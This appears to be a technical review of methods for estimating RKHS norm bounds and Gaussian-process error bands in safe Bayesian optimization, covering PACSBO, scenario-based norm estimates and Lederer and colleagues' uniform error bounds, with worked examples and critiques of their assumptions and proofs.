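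The shortfall is tiny, and multiplying the estimate by 1.01 would have covered it. But it confirms that the second algorithm's output is not a bound, even for a smooth textbook function sampled hundreds of times. The sharp error formula would also fail with this estimate. On an evenly spaced grid of 1,025 points that includes both ends, the interpolant's norm is 4.49877, which is larger than the supposed bound, so B² − ‖s‖² is negative and has no real square root.

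### The reactor test

Wenzel and colleagues then returned to the reactor from the ALKIA-X experiments. The control law looked fairly rough, so they used the Matérn 0 kernel with a length scale of 0.2. The first algorithm estimated the control law's norm at 45.96. To check this value, they interpolated the control law from 50 random states and compared the actual error with the bound 45.96·P(x) on a grid of 100² points. The error never exceeded the bound at these points, and they concluded that the estimate is reliable.

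This check is very easy to pass. The control law is a coolant flow between 0 and 2, so an interpolant of its values can hardly be wrong by much more than 2. The region is a square 0.4 wide, part of which the controller cannot handle, and a typical grid point lies 0.02 to 0.03 from the nearest of the 50 samples. At that distance P is around 0.3 or more, so the check permits an error of more than 10. The permitted error falls below 2 only where P is below 0.044, within a few ten-thousandths of a sample. Few if any grid points are that close, since neighbouring ones are 0.004 apart. A norm estimate several times smaller would most likely have passed too.

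The norm may not be finite. Tokmak and colleagues note that the exact MPC law for linear systems is piecewise affine, so it consists of flat facets that meet at creases. The reactor is nonlinear, but its coolant flow also has hard limits, and a control law that reaches a limit with nonzero slope has a crease there. With one state, a function with a crease can still have a finite norm under Matérn 0, as |x| does. With two states, the same kernel requires Sobolev order 3/2, and a function with a crease along a curve only belongs to orders below 3/2. Such a function lies just outside the RKHS, so no finite B bounds its norm.

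The unlimited growth that Wenzel and colleagues consider easy to detect would be slow in this borderline case, with the interpolant's squared norm rising by about the same amount each time the spacing halved. On a handful of grids, this is easy to mistake for convergence. A fitted β close to zero would be the warning sign, but the paper lists exponents only for the synthetic functions.

### A bump between the samples

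The theorem describes what happens as h goes to zero, but it doesn't specify how small h must be before the trend sets in or give a value for C. Wenzel and colleagues advise starting with a grid dense enough to show the trend. The user can judge this only from the samples.

The earlier spike argument therefore still applies, even though extra smoothness rules out some rough functions. We can add a bump to the straight line, midway between two neighbouring points on the 513-point grid. The bump has height 1, half-width 0.001 and the shape of one period of a cosine. Under Matérn 0, it is smooth enough for every power space the theorem uses, so the new function satisfies the theorem's assumption, as the line does. The new function equals the line on the 513-point grid and on all coarser grids nested in it. Both algorithms therefore return about 1.53 for both functions, with an equally good fit,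 but the norm of the function with the bump is 35.2.

This is consistent with the theorem. The interpolant's norm jumps once the grid is fine enough to resolve the bump, and converges at the predicted rate only after that. The bump makes C very large. In the rough calculation above, C was essentially the square root of the power-space sum, which is a stricter norm of f than the RKHS norm. An engineer who knew C could calculate a valid B from a single grid, but estimating C from the samples again means estimating a norm of f from samples, which was the original problem.

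What would a real guarantee cost? For the running example with ℓ = 1 and samples a distance g apart, including both ends, integration by parts gives

‖f‖² ≤ ‖s‖² + (g²/(2π²))·∫(f − f″)² dx

for any f with a square-integrable second derivative. Suppose the engineer knows that neither |f| nor |f″| exceeds 1. The nine samples of the straight line then prove that B = 1.54 is valid, compared with 1.73 from limits on height and slope alone. So dense samples can improve on prior knowledge, provided someone can justify a number for the second derivative. The line with the bump has a second derivative of almost five million, and any realistic limit would exclude it.

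Wenzel and colleagues acknowledge that with finitely many samples their algorithms are "to some extent heuristic". They compare this to the routine use of the normal approximation for finite samples in statistics, although the central limit theorem describes the limit of infinitely many samples. The comparison is fair, but other theorems bound the finite-sample error of the normal approximation, given a bound on the third moment. The corresponding assumption here would be a bound on C.

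For a control law that a computer can evaluate at will, the heuristic may still be the best option. An engineer can compare the estimates from successive grids, look for a stable exponent and add a margin. Any feature the samples miss has to be narrower than the spacing between hundreds or thousands of them, which is much less plausible than a feature that three measurements miss.

### Requirements that exclude safe exploration

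Like the cone algorithm, both algorithms need values from the whole region, so neither can be used for a safe search. Noise is another obstacle. On the 513-point grid, independent errors with a standard deviation of only 0.01 would add about 13 to the straight line's squared norm of 2.33. Halving the spacing would raise the added amount to about 52, so the sequence has no limit to extrapolate. Wenzel and colleagues leave noisy and restricted measurements to future work. For safe exploration, Tokmak and colleagues (2025) instead compare the unknown function with randomly generated ones.

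The number of samples also grows quickly with the number of inputs. A grid with 81 points per side has 6,561 points in two dimensions and about 43 million in four. Tuning all four gains of the cart-pole controller on the four-dimensional grid, at 30 seconds per run, would take about 41 years. Wenzel and colleagues are working on a version that samples one point at a time, wherever the power function is largest, instead of using a full grid.

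The extrapolation does not yet extend to the squared-exponential kernel either. Its interpolants can converge exponentially fast, but nobody has yet proved a sharp inverse statement for it, so we cannot infer how smooth f is from an observed convergence rate. Evenly spread samples also seem suboptimal for this kernel, since extra samples near the boundary appear to help.

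## Can the norm be estimated with a probability guarantee during safe exploration?

Extrapolating the norm requires exact values from the whole region, but an engineer in the middle of a safe search has only a few noisy values, all from settings close to the first safe one. For this situation, *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) proposes generating thousands of random functions that agree with the measurements so far, calculating the norm of each, and deriving B from those norms. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak and colleagues, 2025) followed with an algorithm that has a tighter bound and a safety theorem. Both algorithms are versions of SafeOpt that recalculate B before every experiment.

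### Random functions that fit the data

Each random function is a sum of N bumps, with N = 500 in most of the 2025 experiments. After t measurements, the computer centres t bumps on the measured settings and scatters the rest uniformly over the region. It draws the weights of the scattered bumps uniformly between −ᾱ and ᾱ, usually with ᾱ = 1. It then solves for the weights of the t centred bumps so that the function matches the measurements to within the noise. Since the function is a finite sum of bumps, the double-sum formula gives its norm exactly.

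If we ignore the noise, we can work out how large these norms tend to be. Let g be the sum of the scattered bumps alone. Solving for the remaining weights amounts to subtracting g's own interpolant from g and adding s, the interpolant through the data. What is left of g is zero at every measured setting, so it is at right angles to s and the squared norms add up. Positive and negative weights are equally likely, so the products of different weights cancel on average. For a random function ρ this gives

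average of ‖ρ‖² = ‖s‖² + (ᾱ²/3)·(N − t)·(average of P² over the region).

Here ᾱ²/3 is the average squared weight, and P is the power function, the length of what is left of a bump.

The measured values enter this formula only through ‖s‖, which was already a lower bound on the norm of f. The measured settings determine P, and the rest of the estimate comes from ᾱ and N, which the user chooses. With N = 500, ᾱ = 1 and no data, a typical norm is √(500/3), or about 12.9. As measurements fill the region, P goes to zero and the random norms approach ‖s‖.

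### PACSBO and the average norm

PACSBO assumes that ‖f‖ is at most the expected norm of the random functions, for any set of measurements. The computer can't calculate this expected value exactly, so it averages the norms of q random functions and adds a margin w for the sampling error:

B ≥ (average of the q norms) + w, with w = (largest possible norm − smallest possible norm)·√(ln(2/δ)/(2q)).

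By Hoeffding's inequality, B is then at least the expected norm with probability 1 − δ, and by the assumption B is also at least ‖f‖.

The assumption is itself a norm bound, because the user assumes that ‖f‖ does not exceed the expected norm, which is determined by ᾱ, N and the data. The probability in the theorem covers only the error in computing the expected norm, and a larger number of random functions would make that error arbitrarily small. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that some functions violate the assumption, especially those with a very large norm when there are few measurements and ᾱ is too small.

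Hoeffding's inequality also makes the bound loose, because w depends on the largest possible norm, however unlikely. A hundred bumps with weights of up to 1 can have a norm of 100 if they are all in the same place. With q = 5,000 and δ = 0.1, a range of 100 gives w = 1.73. In a toy example with these settings and a true norm of 1, PACSBO required B to be at least 5.71 after 5 measurements, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

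### The scenario approach

The 2025 algorithm replaces the average with one of the largest norms. It relies on the scenario approach, which draws random cases, sets a bound covering most of them, and shows how likely the bound is to cover a new case from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues use a general theorem about optimization problems, but a counting argument is enough for a single number such as a norm.

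Let Q be the level that a newly drawn norm exceeds with probability γ. The computer draws m norms, discards the r largest and takes the next one as B. This B is below Q only if at most r of the m norms exceed Q, and the probability of that is

Σᵢ₌₀ʳ (m choose i)·γⁱ·(1 − γ)^(m−i).

The algorithm chooses the largest r for which this sum is at most κ, a second small probability set by the user.

The experiments use m = 1,000, γ = 0.1 and κ = 0.01. On average 100 of the norms exceed Q. For r = 78 the sum is 0.0099, and for r = 79 it is above 0.01, so the algorithm may discard 78 norms and use the 79th largest. The theorem requires that the algorithm may discard at least one norm, which for these values of γ and κ takes at least 64 random functions.

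Theorem 1 rests mainly on the paper's Assumption 2, which is that, given the data, ‖f‖ and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. The theorem guarantees, with confidence at least 1 − κ, that B is at least ‖f‖ with probability at least 1 − γ. Here κ limits the chance of drawing an unrepresentative batch of random functions, and γ limits the chance that f is one of the rare functions with a very large norm, even when the batch is representative. Averaged over the draws of both the batch and f, the norm of f exceeds the 79th largest of 1,000 random norms with probability 79/1001, or 7.9%.

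Combining this with the usual confidence band gives the safety theorem. With confidence at least 1 − κ, every setting the algorithm tries is safe with probability at least (1 − γ)(1 − δ). In the experiments δ = 0.01, so this probability is 0.891, and up to about one machine in nine could try an unsafe setting under the guarantee. An engineer with expensive hardware would want a smaller γ. Using the largest of the 1,000 norms would reduce γ to about 0.005 but would make B larger.

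### What the neural network does

The 2025 algorithm uses a recurrent neural network, a type designed for sequences, to make a first guess at the norm before drawing any random functions. The network receives two sequences with one entry per iteration. One lists the norm of the Gaussian process mean, which usually rises towards ‖f‖ as data accumulate. The other lists the reciprocal of the posterior variance integrated over the region, which measures how densely the experimenter has sampled.

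Tokmak and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 artificial functions with norms between 0.5 and 30. They ran the safe search on each function and recorded both sequences, along with the correct norm, for the whole region and for many smaller parts of it. This produced 280,000 training examples.

The network can only raise B. If its estimate is below the 79th-largest norm, the algorithm ignores it. If the estimate is between the 79th-largest norm and the largest, the algorithm discards fewer norms and sets B to the smallest norm above the estimate. If the estimate exceeds all 1,000 norms, it becomes B. Raising a valid upper bound keeps it valid, so the theorem holds even if the network's estimates are poor.

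The network also saves time. The algorithm compares candidate settings in many small regions, and generating 1,000 random functions for each region would be slow. Instead, the algorithm uses the network's estimate to pick a candidate, and generates the random functions only to check that candidate's safety before the experiment.

PACSBO used a simpler network in a similar way, and in one of its tests the network probably prevented a failure. The true norm was 2, but Tokmak and colleagues deliberately set ᾱ to 0.04, which makes the random functions far too smooth. SafeOpt with B = 0.4 tried an unsafe setting, but PACSBO did not. Tokmak and colleagues note that when ᾱ is too small, the algorithm may return just the network's estimate, and the probability guarantee then means little. The test therefore supports the network, which was trained on functions with known norms, but not the theorem.

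### The weights and the number of bumps act as a prior

The straight-line example shows how much the results depend on ᾱ. Suppose the experimenter has measured f(x) = x exactly at −1, 0 and 1, and uses the running example's kernel with ℓ = 1. The squared norm of the interpolant is 2.3130, and P² averages 0.313 over the interval. The table gives the approximate 79th largest of 1,000 norms with N = 500, leaving out the network. The last column applies the exact-data formula with a safety threshold of −0.5.

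| Largest weight ᾱ | B | Valid for the line (norm 1.5275)? | Valid for the line with a hidden spike (norm 10.1)? | Is the setting 0.5 permitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.524 | No | No | Yes |
| 0.1 | 1.82 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1 | 10.1 | Yes | About half the time | No |

The data, the confidence levels and the algorithm are the same in every row. With ᾱ = 0.1, the experimenter would try the setting 0.5, which is safe if the function is the straight line but would break the machine if the function has a downward spike there. With ᾱ = 1, B is too large to permit that setting. Using the largest of the 1,000 norms to get a smaller γ would also rule it out, even with ᾱ = 0.1, because B would then be around 2.2, and the setting is permitted only up to 2.06.

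The machine with the spike doesn't contradict the theorem, because such a machine is practically impossible under Assumption 2. A sum of 500 broad bumps with small random weights almost never contains a narrow spike of height 1. Choosing ᾱ and N therefore means choosing a prior distribution over functions.

Tokmak and colleagues point out that ᾱ = 1 and N = 500 allow norms of up to 500. A norm of 500 requires all 500 bumps to coincide and all the weights to have full size and the same sign. Most of their experiments use a Matérn kernel with a length scale of 0.1, for which norms on the unit interval are mostly near 13 and hardly ever exceed 30. An unknown function with a norm of 100 is possible under this prior, but B would be too small to bound it.

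Another difficulty is that the assumption has to hold again after every measurement. At iteration t, the random functions have bumps centred on the t settings tried so far. The concrete version in Tokmak and colleagues' appendix requires f to have the same form. But f was fixed before the search began, so its shape can't depend on which settings the algorithm later tries.

### Local norms

A norm bound for the whole region has to cover the most irregular part of f, even if the search never goes there. Both algorithms therefore also estimate norms for smaller regions. The norm of f on a smaller region is never larger than its norm on the whole region, and it can be much smaller. On their conference poster, Tokmak and colleagues show a function on [0, 1] with a steep section in the middle. Its local norm is 10.13 in that section, 0.15 to the left and 0.16 to the right.

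The benefit appears even for the straight line. Its norm on [−1, 1] is 1.5275, and with this value the formula certified the settings from 0.259 to 0.741 after one exact measurement at 0.5. On [0, 1] alone the norm is only 1.08, and the same formula then certifies all of [0, 1].

PACSBO uses three regions: the smallest convex region containing all the measured settings, the same region enlarged by 10%, and the full domain. With a single measurement, the smallest region is a point, and with measurements at both ends of an interval, it is the full interval. The 2025 algorithm instead places several cubes of increasing size around every measured setting. In each cube, it estimates a norm and looks for the most uncertain setting worth trying. It then runs the experiment on the most uncertain of these candidates.

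The cubes also help when there are many dials. SafeOpt checks a finite grid of settings, and with six dials, a grid with only eight points per dial has 262,144 settings. On the full region, neighboring points are 0.14 apart, more than the kernel's length scale of 0.1, so a measurement gives little information about even the nearest untried setting. In a cube with edges of 0.05, the same number of points gives a spacing of 0.007.

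Part of the reduction in B comes from a rule rather than from data. The number of bumps is normally 500 times the width of the cube, so a cube of width 0.1 gets 50 bumps and a typical starting norm of 4.1 instead of 12.9. This is reasonable if f is about equally irregular everywhere, but Tokmak and colleagues expect otherwise. Their example is a system whose state is multiplied by a number a at every step. The state slowly shrinks to zero if a = 0.9999 but grows without limit if a = 1.0001, so a tiny change in the setting can make the score collapse. They use this to argue for ignoring unsafe areas. But a cube around a safe setting near that boundary extends across it, and random functions that are equally irregular everywhere don't reflect this sudden drop. The local estimate is therefore most likely to be too small at the edge of the safe set, where the algorithm looks for new settings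 to permit.

### Synthetic functions

To test the norm estimate by itself, Tokmak and colleagues created 200 functions with norms drawn uniformly between 1 and 10. Each function was a sum of 100 to 1,000 random bumps, with the weights scaled to give the chosen norm. They added randomly placed measurements one at a time and recalculated B after each. B became tighter with more data, and it was too small for only two of the 200 functions, while γ = 0.1 allows about 20.

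The test functions, like the sampled ones, are sums of many randomly placed bumps, and the two groups differ mainly in overall size. A typical sampled function has a norm of about 13 before any data, while no test function had a norm above 10. If f and the sampled functions had come from the same distribution, B would have been too small about 8% of the time at any one iteration, unless the network raised it. The observed rate was 1%, probably because ᾱ and N were set generously for these functions. The test didn't include functions with norms above 10 or with a single steep section, and its measurements came from the whole region, unlike those in a safe search.

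The next experiment was a complete search on one synthetic function with a true norm of 5. The new algorithm stayed safe and found the maximum. SafeOpt with B = 1 tried unsafe settings, and SafeOpt with B = 25 explored too cautiously to find the maximum in the available iterations. Both guesses are off by a factor of five, and the comparison doesn't show how SafeOpt would have done with a moderately cautious guess such as 8 or 10. SafeOpt also had no local cubes. When Tokmak and colleagues removed the cubes from their own algorithm, it explored less well, so part of its advantage comes from the cubes rather than from estimating the norm.

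They repeated this experiment with kernels that differed from the one used to create the function. The algorithm still explored safely, although the theory doesn't cover a wrong kernel.

### Simulated robots and a real pendulum

The robot tests imitate the move from a simulator to a real machine. Tokmak and colleagues trained control policies in six standard simulated environments and then changed the physics. For example, they lengthened the pole on a cart from 0.6 to 0.8, weakened the engine of a car that has to climb a hill, and exposed a lunar lander to wind. The old policies were still safe but no longer optimal. The safe search then tuned a constant correction, made up of one to eight numbers, to the policy's outputs.

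The new algorithm improved the reward in all six environments without a safety violation. SafeOpt with a small B often violated the safety limit, for instance by crashing the lander. With a large B, it mostly explored very little or stopped early. In the two environments with the most tunable parameters, a running half-cheetah with six and a four-legged "ant" with eight, SafeOpt made no noticeable progress even with a small B, because its grid was too coarse. Part of the new algorithm's advantage again comes from the cubes.

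Both algorithms also tuned a controller on a real Furuta pendulum, in which a motor swings a horizontal arm to balance a pendulum attached to its end. Tokmak and colleagues used PACSBO to tune two of the controller's gains and had no failures in 15 samples. The 2025 algorithm tuned the same two gains from a single safe starting point. All its experiments were safe, and the controller performed much better after 30 iterations.

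These runs show that the method is practical on hardware, where nobody knows the true norm. They can't confirm the probability level, because testing a guarantee that allows one machine in nine to fail would require many different machines.

### Is the unknown function a random draw?

Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge the weakness of Assumption 2. In the frequentist setting, f is a fixed function, and nobody can sample from the process that produced it. They concede that generating random functions imposes a prior on f, and write that "we essentially are in the Bayesian setting". Theorem 1 therefore gives a marginal guarantee rather than a frequentist one.

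They defend the assumption with three arguments. Mixing frequentist and Bayesian methods is common in statistics. SafeOpt also restricts f, as any such method must. Their restriction lets the data change B, whereas SafeOpt keeps its initial guess of B throughout the search.

The last argument is strong. If an engineer using SafeOpt guesses a B that is far too large, more data will not reduce it. If the engineer instead chooses an ᾱ that is far too large, the excess in B shrinks along with P as measurements accumulate. An ᾱ that is too small is harder to correct, because B can rise through ‖s‖ only after a measurement has revealed the function's roughness, and by then the machine may be broken. The network may catch the error earlier, but this is not guaranteed.

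The comparison with SafeOpt's assumption is less convincing, because a valid B gives a frequentist guarantee. Assumption 2 is also harder to refute, since an experimenter with only one f can't compare its norm with a distribution. A manufacturer of many similar machines could measure a few of them thoroughly and choose ᾱ and N to match.

Wenzel and colleagues, including Tokmak, class both algorithms as methods that treat the unknown function as random, which they consider unsuitable for many control problems. If an engineer accepts a distribution over functions, the norm may not be needed. For example, a method from 2026 derives its safety limits directly from sampled functions.

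### From one iteration to the whole search

Theorem 1 covers a single iteration, but a search needs a valid B before every experiment. Tokmak and colleagues state in a corollary that B is valid at all iterations simultaneously, still with probability at least 1 − γ. In their proof, the algorithm keeps the smaller of the new bound and the previous one at each iteration. They argue that a bound that was valid at the previous iteration is still valid now.

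This reasoning doesn't work for bounds that are each valid only with some probability. Suppose the first bound is too small for machines 1 to 10 out of 100, and the second is too small for machines 11 to 20. Each bound is valid for 90% of the machines, but the smaller of the two is valid for only 80%, because always keeping the smaller bound favors bounds that are too small. In a real search the failures probably overlap a lot, because every bound concerns the same f and uses much of the same data. The loss in probability may therefore be small, but the proof doesn't show that it is zero.

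In the version of the paper that carries the AISTATS 2025 proceedings notice, the algorithm listing contradicts the proof because it keeps the larger bound. This rule would make the corollary easy to prove, since if the first bound is valid, all later ones are at least as large and so are valid too. But B could then never shrink as data arrive, which would defeat the purpose of the method. B also starts at infinity, so under the printed rule it would stay infinite. Since the reported bounds do become tighter with more data, the printed rule is most likely a misprint, and the guarantee for the whole search lacks a valid proof.

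If the number of experiments is fixed in advance, dividing both γ and κ by that number fixes the problem. With 30 planned experiments, the 30 failure probabilities then add up to no more than the original levels, and about 2,400 random functions per experiment are enough if B is the largest of their norms. This widens the band, and the fix still depends on Assumption 2.

The local cubes add more bounds, because each region has its own estimated norm. With three cubes around each setting, 30 experiments produce 91 regions, including the full one. The algorithm picks its next setting from the region with the most uncertain candidate. The proof gives a probability guarantee for each region separately, but not for all of them at once.

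### Back to a known norm

The same group then applied the scenario approach to measurement noise. In *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) replace the usual limit on the noise with the largest of a set of random draws, taken at each iteration from a noise distribution that the user can simulate. The method can handle heavy-tailed noise and noise that depends on the setting.

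This December 2025 paper again assumes that the RKHS norm is known. The norm appears in the multiplier β and in the rule for enlarging the safe set, but the paper gives no method for estimating it. The scenario approach is also easier to justify for noise than for the norm, because an engineer can repeat a measurement a thousand times at a safe setting to see how the readings scatter, but the machine has only one function f.

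## Does assuming a random function avoid the norm?

An engineer who accepts a probability distribution over functions, as the norm estimates of Tokmak and colleagues require, can derive a confidence band directly from it. *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control* (Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche, 2019) derives such a band without a bound B. It assumes that f is a sample path, meaning one function drawn at random from a Gaussian process with kernel k, and that the measurement errors are independent and normally distributed with a known variance λ.

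### From a grid to every setting

Under these assumptions, the data leave f(x) at any one setting with a normal distribution, whose mean is μ(x) and whose standard deviation is σ(x). The probability that f(x) lies more than c·σ(x) from μ(x) is then at most exp(−c²/2). For M settings, the probability that this happens at one or more of them is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, M·exp(−c²/2). Statisticians call this step a union bound. Setting the sum equal to δ gives c = √β, with

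β = 2 ln(M/δ).

For a million settings and δ = 0.01, β = 2 ln(10⁸) ≈ 36.8, so the band is μ(x) ± 6.1·σ(x). (As in Sui and colleagues, β here is the square of the multiplier.)

If the machine's dial has finitely many positions, the derivation ends here. For a continuous dial, Lederer and colleagues imagine a grid fine enough that every setting lies within a distance τ of some grid point. M is then the smallest number of points that achieves this, known as the covering number. Take any setting x and its nearest grid point x′. The error at x splits into three parts:

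|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(x′)| + |f(x′) − μ(x′)| + |μ(x′) − μ(x)|.

1. The first part is at most L·τ, where L is a Lipschitz constant of f.
2. The last part is at most L_μ·τ. The mean is a weighted sum of n bumps, one per measurement, so its slope is at most L_μ = L_k·√n·‖(K + λI)⁻¹y‖, where L_k is the steepest slope of the kernel.
3. The middle part is at most √β·σ(x′), by the union bound on the grid.
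4. The band should contain σ(x) instead of σ(x′), and the two differ by at most ω(τ) = √(2τL_k(1 + n·‖(K + λI)⁻¹‖·max k)). The function ω is a modulus of continuity, a limit on how much σ can change over a distance τ. The matrix norm in it is at most 1/λ.

Adding these up gives their Theorem 3.1. With probability at least 1 − δ, at all settings simultaneously,

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ √β·σ(x) + Δ, with Δ = (L + L_μ)τ + √β·ω(τ).

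The grid is used only in the proof, so nobody has to compute anything on it, and the user can make τ as small as they like. Suppose an experimenter takes ten measurements on the interval [−1, 1], with measured values between −1 and 1, and sets λ = 0.01. The experimenter uses the squared-exponential kernel, exp(−|x − z|²), and supplies a very cautious L of 1,000. The table uses δ = 0.01 and replaces the matrix norm with its upper bound, 1/λ.

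| Grid points M | Multiplier √β | Added width Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 6.07 | 0.36 |
| 10⁸ | 6.79 | 0.040 |
| 10¹⁰ | 7.43 | 0.0044 |
| 10¹² | 8.03 | 0.00047 |

Making the grid a hundred times finer reduces Δ about ninefold but raises the multiplier by less than 0.8, because β depends only on the logarithm of M. Doubling L would not change any number in the table. An engineer can therefore overestimate L by a large factor and barely widen the band, whereas doubling B doubles the part of a norm-based band that comes from B.

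The covering number grows much faster when the region has more dimensions. With four dimensions, each 2π wide, τ = 10⁻⁸ gives a multiplier of about 13.

Choosing settings based on earlier results also raises the multiplier only slightly. If f is a random draw, its distribution given the data is the same however the experimenter picked the settings. For a search with 30 experiments, it is enough to divide δ by 30, and the multiplier for a million settings then goes from 6.07 to 6.61. The penalty that Hu and Simchi-Levi proved for adaptive choices does not apply here because it concerns the worst fixed f.

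The norm-based band used throughout the earlier examples allows normally distributed noise, and it requires only a limit on the noise's tails, not an exact distribution. Lederer and colleagues also count allowing normal noise as an advantage over earlier bands, which they describe as limited to bounded noise, but it is not an advantage over this one.

### A slope limit from the prior

The theorem still contains L, which simplified physical models often supply for control systems, according to Lederer and colleagues. When no such value is available, their Theorem 3.2 derives L from the prior, the distribution assumed for f before any data.

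Under a smooth kernel, the slope of a sample path is itself a sample path of another Gaussian process, whose kernel is the mixed second derivative of k. Bounding the slope therefore means bounding the maximum of a Gaussian process. The proof first limits the average maximum by counting how many settings have noticeably different slopes. It then uses the Borell–TIS inequality, which states that such a maximum rarely exceeds its average by much. For one dial on an interval of length r, with probability at least 1 − δ_L,

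L = s·√(2 ln(2/δ_L)) + 12√6·max(s, √(r·L′))

is a valid Lipschitz constant. Here s is the largest standard deviation of the slope, and L′ is the Lipschitz constant of the slope's kernel. With several dials, the user applies a similar formula to each partial derivative and takes the length of the resulting list of numbers. The user now supplies neither B nor L, and the total failure probability is at most δ + δ_L.

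For the squared-exponential kernel in the table, s = 1.41 and L′ = 3.90, so δ_L = 0.01 gives L = 87. This limit is very loose, because the expected number of times the slope crosses a given level shows that at most 1% of paths ever get steeper than about 4.6. But the looseness hardly matters, since the results in the table were already acceptable with L = 1,000.

Theorem 3.2 requires a kernel with continuous derivatives up to the fourth order, which excludes the running example's kernel, exp(−|x − z|/ℓ). That kernel's sample paths are as jagged as Brownian motion and have no finite L. Theorem 3.1 does not apply to this kernel on a continuous dial either, although the union bound alone still works on a finite list of settings.

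### Two simulated machines

Lederer and colleagues applied the band to controllers that make a machine follow a planned path. The unknown function f is one term in the machine's equations of motion. The controller subtracts the estimate μ to cancel f and uses ordinary feedback to correct the remaining deviation from the path. With probability at least 1 − δ, this deviation eventually becomes no larger than the band's half-width divided by a number that depends on the feedback gains.

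The first simulation used f(x) = 1 − sin(x₁) + 1/(1 + exp(−x₂)), with 81 noisy measurements covering only part of the region. Both δ and δ_L were 0.01, and τ was 10⁻⁸. The derived L was 10 to 100 times too large. The guaranteed region and the actual deviation both grew where data were sparse, but the guarantee was rather conservative. The second simulation used a robot arm with two joints, again with 81 measurements. With L assumed known, the analysis gave an area that the arm would not leave once it had settled.

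Lederer and colleagues chose both functions, so the simulations show how wide the band is in practice but do not test the 1% failure probability. The first function, f, also isn't a possible draw from the process they assumed, because sample paths of the squared-exponential process extend to all complex inputs without poles, while the last term of f has poles at some of them. That term also excludes f from the kernel's RKHS, so no norm bound exists for it either.

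The sample paths of this process come arbitrarily close to every continuous function, though the paper describes them, less accurately, as all the continuous functions. The probability of a path falling that close to a given function is positive but may be tiny, and a guarantee that holds on average over all paths gives little assurance about such a rare group.

### Paths and RKHS functions hardly overlap

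Assuming that a function is random does not imply that its norm is bounded, nor does a bounded norm imply that the function is random. The squared norm is ‖f‖² = Σⱼ cⱼ²/λⱼ, where the cⱼ are the coefficients of f in the kernel's basis functions. In a Gaussian process sample path, each cⱼ is √λⱼ times an independent standard normal number, so the squared norm is a sum of infinitely many squared standard normals, which is infinite with probability 1.

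*When does a Gaussian process have its paths in a reproducing kernel* (2024) states that the paths of a Gaussian process lie in its own kernel's RKHS in "basically no situation of interest". They may lie in the larger RKHS of a different kernel. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* presents Driscoll's zero–one law, by which a given RKHS contains a path with probability either zero or one. Even when the probability is one, the norm in the larger space varies from path to path, so a certificate based on that norm would still need a bound on it.

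The functions with a finite norm together have probability zero under the Gaussian process. For example, the straight line f(x) = x satisfies the norm bound B = 1.5275 under the running example's kernel, but it is not a typical path of the corresponding process.

On a finite list of a million settings, a sample path of the running example's process has a finite norm of almost exactly 1,000. A norm-based band would need a multiplier of at least 1,000 to cover such a path. The union bound, which assumes a random function, needs only 6.1 because it is allowed to miss the rare paths that stray far from μ. The norm-based band has to cover every function of norm 1,000, including those that put all their irregularity in one place.

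When f is very regular, the random-function band is wider. After exact measurements of the straight line at −1, 0 and 1, σ(0.5) = 0.680. On a million settings, the random-function band has a half-width of 4.1 at 0.5, while the exact-data formula with the true norm gives 0.10. With B = 6.3, the exact-data formula would also give 4.1.

### Hyperparameters

Choosing the prior means choosing a kernel and its hyperparameters, such as the length scale and the overall variance, and data can be evidence against that choice. If the function is a sample path of the prior, measured exactly at n points, the squared norm of the interpolant is n on average. For the straight line measured at nine evenly spaced points, it is only 2.33, and fewer than 2% of sample paths give a value that low. A statistician would conclude that the assumed variance is too large. Replacing it with the maximum-likelihood estimate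 would make the band about half as wide.

That adjustment is risky in a safe search, where all the data come from a region in which the function may vary unusually little. Lederer, Umlauft and Hirche (2021), in *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, demonstrate the problem with f(x) = (1 − tanh(100x₂))·x₁, which is almost zero where x₂ is positive, almost 2x₁ where x₂ is negative, and changes steeply in between. They took 20 measurements, all with x₂ ≥ 0, fitted the hyperparameters by maximum likelihood, and found that the band did not contain the function on part of the region.

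Their remedy adds prior knowledge to the fit. The user states roughly how large f and its slopes may become, and the fit rejects hyperparameters under which such values would be too improbable. Over 1,000 repetitions, this significantly reduced the failures. However, the limits they entered were the function's true maximum values, 8 for the height and 2 and 400 for the two slopes, and an engineer who knew those slopes would already have a Lipschitz constant.

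The remedy is also weaker than it looks because, as they acknowledge, its conditions are necessary but not sufficient. It compares the user's limits with a sharper version of Theorem 3.2's formula for the steepest slope. For the squared-exponential example above, this version gives about 48 instead of 87. A user who expects slopes of 40 would find this kernel acceptable, even though at most 1% of its paths have slopes above 4.6.

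The 2021 paper also argues that a random-function assumption remains valid when the hyperparameters are wrong. A new length scale can push ‖f‖ above a fixed B, but the paper claims that under a Gaussian process it only makes f more or less probable. That claim is wrong for the running example's kernel. As the steps along a sample path shrink, the sum of its squared changes approaches 2/ℓ per unit of distance. Each path therefore determines its own length scale, and a path drawn with ℓ = 1 is impossible under ℓ = 2. The effect may be mild for a fixed data set, but the theorem no longer guarantees the stated probability.

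(Anyone implementing the band should take ω from the 2019 paper. The 2021 version prints an extra factor τ in the corresponding constant, which would make Δ much too small.)

### Unknown hyperparameters

In *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021) treat the length scales as random too. The user supplies a hyperprior, a probability distribution over length scales. The method combines it with the data using Bayes' rule and finds a lower and an upper length scale, ϑ′ and ϑ″, that enclose the true one with probability at least 1 − δ.

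The band then has to cover every length scale in this range. For the kernels they allow, shortening the length scale from ϑ to ϑ′ can reduce the weight on any frequency by at most a factor of ϑ/ϑ′. It follows that

σ_ϑ(x) ≤ √(ϑ″/ϑ′)·σ_ϑ′(x)

for every ϑ in the range, so the standard deviation at the shortest length scale, suitably enlarged, covers all the others. With several dials, the ratios for the separate length scales multiply under the square root. The means also differ between length scales, by an amount that the theorem limits using the size of the measurements. The complete multiplier is

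√(ϑ″/ϑ′)·(√β + 2‖y‖/√λ),

where √β is the largest multiplier needed for any single length scale in the range, and ‖y‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared measurements. If each of the single-length-scale bands holds with probability 1 − ρ, the final one holds with probability (1 − δ)(1 − ρ).

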